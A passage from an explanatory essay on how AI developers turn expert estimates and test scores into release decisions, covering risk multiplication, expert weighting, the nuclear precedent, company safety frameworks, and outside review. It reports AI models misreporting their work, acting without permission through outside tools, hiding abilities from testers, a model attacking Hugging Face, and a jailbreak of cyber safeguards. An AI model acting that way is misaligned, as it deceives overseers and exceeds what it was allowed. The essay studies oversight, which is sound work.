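| Damage per successful attack | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
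| **Expected annual damage** | **$13.8 million** | **$104.5 million** |

The two experts' totals differ by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The expected damage without AI was $12 million. The first expert thinks AI would barely change that figure, while the second thinks it would make it nearly nine times as high. With ten quantities, as in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the same disagreement on each would make the totals differ by a factor of about 58.

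If the second expert's estimates were randomly higher for some quantities and lower for others, the differences would partly cancel, and the typical gap for ten quantities would be about 3.6-fold. But experts, like the two groups in the pilot, often have a general view of how useful AI is to criminals, and that view is likely to push all their estimates in the same direction.

The total also depends on how the experts' answers are averaged. Averaging the two experts' estimates for each quantity before multiplying gives the numbers in the original example and a total of $42 million, while averaging their totals gives $59 million. SaferAI's method is closer to averaging the totals. A computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times for each expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied together.

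### When the steps are linked

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier successes into account. Suppose the AI-assisted attackers aim half of their attempts at companies with weak security and half at companies with strong security:

| | Weak security | Strong security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Step 2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Step 3 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
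| **All three steps** | **33.6%** | **0.2%** | **16.9%** |

The true success rate is 16.9%, but multiplying the three averages gives 7%. The expected damage would be about $101 million, not $42 million. The rates differ because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a company with weak security, which makes the next steps easier. The correct probabilities to multiply are 40% for the first step, about 54% for the second given success at the first, and about 79% for the third given success at both. As with safeguards that fail together, the separate averages are not enough to calculate the overall rate.

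Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability of harm. If breaking in usually sets off an alarm, attackers who get past that first step will succeed at the second less often than its average success rate suggests.

SaferAI rightly asks its experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded, but this is hard to do because they must imagine which attackers and targets would be left by that point. The method also leaves out some links. For example, more criminals might attempt an attack if AI made it more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this.

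Murray and colleagues also point out that every estimate in every scenario depends on accurate test scores. If a model hides its abilities in testing, or the testers fail to bring them out, all the steps will look harder than they are. They expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it.

### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gives every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will know them before the study ends.

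For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers: one that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 90% of the true values should fall between the lowest and highest numbers. Here are two invented experts who answer ten questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
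|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest number | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle numbers | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between the middle and highest numbers | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the highest number | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| **Statistical accuracy** | | **0.55** | **0.002** |

Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by chance. If *s*ᵢ is the share of true values in each of the four rows, *p*ᵢ is the expected share and *n* is the number of questions, the model calculates

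2*n* · Σ *s*ᵢ · ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second expert was too confident, since six of the ten true values fell outside their ranges.

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are. It also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off. In practice, accuracy affects the weights most. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative as the first's, the first expert would still get about 150 times the second's weight before any cut-off is applied.

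The best evidence for the model comes from 33 professional studies with 320 experts, all done after 2006. Of these experts, 227 had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and half were below 0.005. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with acceptable accuracy. Cooke's weights gave the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 26 studies, equal weights did in three, and averaging the experts' numbers directly did in the other four.

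That comparison gives Cooke's weights an advantage because it uses the same questions to set and test them. When researchers set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, Cooke's weights lost some accuracy but still beat equal weights overall. Nearly all the data come from people who use the method, so further independent tests would be useful.

Easier ways of choosing good experts do not seem to work. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as weighting them equally. In the few studies where experts rated one another, those with higher ratings tended to perform worse. In an early study, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict how well they would do on questions in their own field.

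If SaferAI's nine experts were typical of the 320, only two or three would have had acceptable accuracy. SaferAI could find out which ones by asking them to predict, for example, next quarter's ransomware payments. Murray and colleagues also hope to register predictions about uplift studies in advance. Very inaccurate predictions would be a good reason to give an expert less weight, though accurate ones would not prove that the expert can judge an unprecedented catastrophe.

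### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team traced the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined these probabilities to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the study's summary, an accident that killed 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

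The commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reasons included poor data and the difficulty of estimating the probability of failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables several safety systems. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the summary and said that it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

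Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so it had pointed to this kind of accident even though its estimate of the total risk may have been badly wrong.

The total is still hard to check. US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1975, with one core melt. At the rate the study estimated, 4,000 reactor-years would produce 0.2 core melts on average. If the true rate were five times higher, the average would be one. Exactly one core melt is only about twice as likely at the higher rate, so the record provides little evidence about which rate is right.

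In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using the numbers more widely. It later called its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", which would mean deciding by the numbers alone. For example, a company that wants to change something at its plant can calculate how much the change would raise the risk of core damage. The increase must be small, the plant must keep enough safety margin, and the company cannot remove one of the plant's several layers of protection even if the calculated risk is low.

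A developer could also treat a calculated risk as one requirement among several, but it would have less reason than a nuclear regulator to trust the number. Engineers can test thousands of valves to learn how often they stick, while SaferAI has to rely on opinions about criminals who change their methods. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, whereas a new AI model may replace the last one within months.

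### False precision

The main objection to these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. A figure of $42 million seems to come from data, even if it is five opinions multiplied together, and people who repeat it will often leave out the range. The figure is also easy to manipulate. A developer that lowered all five quantities in the example by 10% would reduce the total by 41%, and a reviewer might not object to any of the five changes.

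Murray and colleagues reply that vague words have the same uncertainty but hide it. Two experts can agree that a model gives criminals "significant" help when one means 10% more attacks and the other means ten times as many. Such a claim is also hard to disprove. But if a model of the risk predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, someone can go back and find out which estimate was wrong. One of SaferAI's scenarios already makes such a prediction. Once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, each ransomware group should carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data, and security companies should be able to notice the increase.

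Reviewers can also check individual numbers before any attack happens. To test their procedure, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario without AI, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the scenario to a security expert for review. He objected to all three altered probabilities. The test involved only one expert, and the changes may have been obvious, but the same test would be hard to run on a verdict of "moderate risk".

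The reply is convincing for common crimes, although even there it will be difficult to separate the effect of AI from changes in policing and defences. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the outcomes needed to fit a formula or check an estimate are missing. Even a clearly stated estimate may therefore never be corrected.

Even so, an uncertain estimate is sometimes enough for a decision. If the developer in the invented example had set a limit of $200 million a year, both experts' totals would be below it, and their disagreement would not affect the decision. With a limit of $50 million, one total would be below it and the other above. The average, $59 million, would be above the limit, but a small change to either expert's estimates could bring it below. The developer would do better to find out which steps account for most of the disagreement and run an uplift study on those before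 it decides.

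## Who makes the decision and who can check it

A limit on expected damage protects people only if someone sets it, judges the estimates honestly and holds back any model that exceeds it. Frontier developers mostly do all three themselves, and they profit from releases. For every method of reaching a verdict, it therefore matters how a developer could manipulate the result and whether anyone outside would notice.

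### How developers divide the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide whether the model has reached that level of capability, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the panel decides that the model has reached that level, it then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

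OpenAI's panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, which it can renew.

Anthropic used to tie required safeguards to fixed capability levels. Since February 2026 it has instead published a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes capability thresholds, but the main product is a written argument about how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

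| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Role of test scores | Scores above a preset level suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold | Scores are evidence in a written argument, with no fixed list of tests |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the report, and staff who criticise it |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
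| Who can intervene | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the case depends heavily on risks from other companies' models |
| Outside review | Optional | Compulsory only in certain cases |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint members of its board.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. It sets an "alert threshold" for each test, low enough to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

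OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a fixed rule to decide when people must examine a model more closely, then rely on judgement to interpret what those people find. This seems reasonable, provided that the rule is sensitive enough and people act when it calls for a review. But neither company has to treat a model as dangerous because of a score alone.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that new test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability had reached the company's Critical level. It gathered more evidence and, according to *Path to Astra*, concluded by 1 September that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had already applied some restrictions as soon as it was in doubt. If Anthropic had done the same by default, its uncertain verdicts on automated research would have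 mattered less.

### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers how they must get from evidence to a decision. For each systemic risk, they must define tiers of risk in advance, or explain why tiers are unsuitable and use other criteria. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, although signatories may also include propensities or estimates of the probability of harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

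The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

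The Code's approach is closest to structured judgement. It requires stated criteria for a verdict, but it doesn't set the tiers, the margin or a formula for overall risk. Two companies could therefore follow it faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

The list of risks is less flexible, and this has already affected which risks OpenAI covers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the EU Code, which OpenAI cannot change on its own, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. This document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

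### Bending the scores

A developer wants a high score on a capability test for its launch announcement and a low score on the same test for its safety assessment. A dishonest developer could get the low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Anthropic's kernel test showed how much a score can depend on the scaffold. OpenAI tells its testers to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but readers of the results have to trust that the testers did so.

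Repeating a test can also help a model pass. Suppose a developer requires its model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, and the model's true rate is 94%. With 500 randomly chosen requests, it has about a 20% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh requests and reports the best result, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Every reported number would be genuine, but a formula that used the best one would give the wrong verdict. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, because engineers are more likely to look for a fault in the test when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them.

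*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the scores they chose. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance would have made the highest score too high.

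The remedy for selective reporting is to register the number of runs and the scoring rule beforehand, then report every run. Training on the test is harder to detect, because the final score looks the same whether the model learned the skill or the answers. An outside body could help by keeping the test secret, but then other researchers couldn't check whether the test is any good.

### Bending the judgement

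Holistic judgement is easier to bias than a formula because nobody has to change a number. A panel that wants to approve a model can give more weight to the reassuring evidence and write a reasonable explanation. Its members may not notice they are doing this.

Commercial pressure can also reduce the evidence available for judging a model's safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, whereas earlier tests had lasted months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for benchmarks but much less so for red-teaming, where a tester may need weeks to discover what a model can do.

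Outsiders also find it hard to learn who is assessing a model. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Unlike a benchmark score, a panel's verdict depends on who its members are, so a change in staff can alter the standard without any change to the written policy.

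A developer can also weaken a safety requirement shortly before a model has to meet it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. This may be right, but Anthropic would have been more credible if it had said so a year earlier.

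Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research several times. It revised the definition on 2 April 2026, about a week before it published its verdict that Claude Mythos Preview was below the threshold. In July it ruled out another case, in which AI offsets a slowdown in progress. If AI progress would have fallen to half its previous pace without help from AI, and AI doubles it back to the old pace, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though half of that pace depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives little sign of the runaway acceleration it is worried about. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

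OpenAI had not settled its standard for the Critical level when it announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it had expected to update its framework before it had such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold. It published the model's system card on 3 September.

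Some of the new safeguards were substantial. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that checks every token (a small piece of text) a model produces and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, so the new rules may be stricter than the old ones would have been. But the company specified its safeguards while it had a finished model waiting, when the temptation to choose a standard it can meet is greatest.

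Both companies also allow for less careful competitors. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must announce the reduction, judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If several companies adopted this clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company without breaking the rules.

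None of this proves that money or convenience changed a particular verdict, but outsiders may not be able to tell an honest correction from a convenient one.

### The argument over binding thresholds

Supporters of binding thresholds want developers to commit themselves before a finished product is at stake. Anthropic did this in its first policy, from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Outsiders can check such a promise more easily than a promise to exercise good judgement. People can also plan around it, such as prospective employees deciding whether to join and politicians deciding whether to legislate.

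Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post defending the new policy, recalls Anthropic employees describing the old one as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes that people had too easily got the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably, and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

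The defence combines two separate arguments. The first is that fixed rules become obsolete, and Anthropic has good evidence for this. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic thought the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for more testing instead. Anthropic also found that requiring a full round of tests every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. A company that kept such rules on principle would waste effort that it could have put into addressing real dangers.

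The other argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. This would justify dropping a binding promise even if its thresholds were perfect. But it is a forecast, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Every developer can also use the same argument to explain why the others should stop first.

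Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both conditions require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, which Anthropic will rarely have. It may pause in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

The first argument supports changing thresholds, but it doesn't require letting the developer change them at any time. A company could apply each revision only to models whose testing has not yet begun. If the old threshold is clearly mistaken, it could publish two verdicts on the current model, one under each version, so that outsiders could see whether the revision affected the outcome. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so the question of which version to apply would have come up often.

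OpenAI's framework has attracted the opposite criticism, that it commits the company to too little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that it "isn’t much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the level of assurance. A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" will not become obsolete, but a critic would struggle to show that OpenAI had violated it.

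### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

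OpenAI let these failures stop the release, however well the model did elsewhere. In this respect the decision resembles the minimum rule. An index that averaged honesty with coding skill, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks might have shown an improvement.

Neither failure falls under the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and self-improvement. The framework mentions deception as something that could undermine the case for a model's safeguards, but sets no score at which a release must stop. People at OpenAI seem to have judged the model not good enough, even though a strict reading of the tracked thresholds might have allowed its release. This is evidence that discretion can work against a company's commercial interest.

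It is less clear how far the decision went against that interest. The company already had a recent flagship model to sell and planned to train further models from the same base. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. Since an agent that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, the case gives little indication of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but its safety staff considered dangerous. However, thezvi thought that Anthropic had the stronger model at the time, so the delay did hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

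GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new model is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1.

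The two decisions may still be consistent, because the newer model's fault could be much milder or rarer. To check, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests of honesty, and the worst score OpenAI would accept. A fixed limit on deception, published before either model was tested, would have made the comparison simple. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. More reviews give staff more chances to stop a model, but they don't show outsiders where the limit is.

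### What outside testers can verify

Outside testers often examine a version of the system that the public never uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to keep this ability from ordinary users, after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that, in its own external red-teaming campaigns, the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but AISI could not properly test that version.

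OpenAI may well have fixed the problem. But AISI, the only body outside the company's control that had broken the safeguards, could not confirm the repair, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait. Checking that the original jailbreak no longer worked would have been a weak test, since a skilled attacker would try variations. AISI would have needed roughly as much time with the new version as it had with the old one. A developer could easily agree not to release a model until whoever found a serious weakness has had a fixed number of days to attack the repaired system.

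Shakeel Hashim concludes in the Transformer article that developers should not make the final decision. The GPT-5.5 case supports a more modest conclusion, that the tester needs access to the final system. Giving the tester a veto would go further, because the tester would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as measure it.

Better reporting helps people who cannot test a model themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It asks developers to report what a test measures and how it relates to a threat, how they scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability, how people did on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. A reader could use this to spot weaknesses in the developer's argument, such as a weak scaffold or a missing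 human baseline, but not to find a test that the developer ran and left out.

Anthropic's outside review goes further, because reviewers may see the risk report with almost nothing removed. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve them. Their public comments cover the reasoning, the conclusions and the parts Anthropic withheld from everyone else. METR's criticism of the survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much such a reviewer can find.

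Review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so wrongly deciding that it hasn't can also remove the requirement for someone to check that decision. The reviewers have 30 days from about when the board receives the report, so they may finish after the model is in use.

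In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could fix several of the problems above, because they could count how often staff ran a test, see results left out of the system card, and read each panel member's opinion before the panel confers. METR's investigators did some of this work at OpenAI in August, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

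Terms of access limit what evaluators can achieve. An evaluator who can see everything but publish nothing without permission can warn the company but no one else. One who depends on a single developer for income or future access has a reason to be lenient. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards would make verdicts easier to compare, but the body's independence would also be in question if the companies chose its leaders or paid for its work.

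### Audits and the law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The Act therefore makes some voluntary promises legally binding for as long as they remain in the framework.

A law that makes companies keep their own rules gives them a reason to promise less and write vague rules, unless it also sets a minimum for what the rules must contain, as the EU Code does with measurable tiers. If a company publishes "we will not release a model that refuses fewer than 95% of these requests", it clearly breaks that rule by releasing a model that refuses 94%. It is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a rule such as "we will release a model only if we consider the risk acceptable".

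The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will face the same difficulty. An auditor can easily establish whether a company ran the tests it listed, reported every run and got the required signatures. Anthropic already commissions a review like this about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its procedures. Such a review would catch a developer that ignored a fixed rule, but not one that followed every step and then made a bad judgement.

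An auditor could still test judgement indirectly, with a version of the insurance company's noise audit. It could give a second panel, with no stake in the AI company, the evidence from several past releases without the verdicts. The AI company could not prepare for this test by training its model. If the second panel were regularly more cautious, this would suggest that commercial pressure or a shared habit of optimism was affecting the original one.
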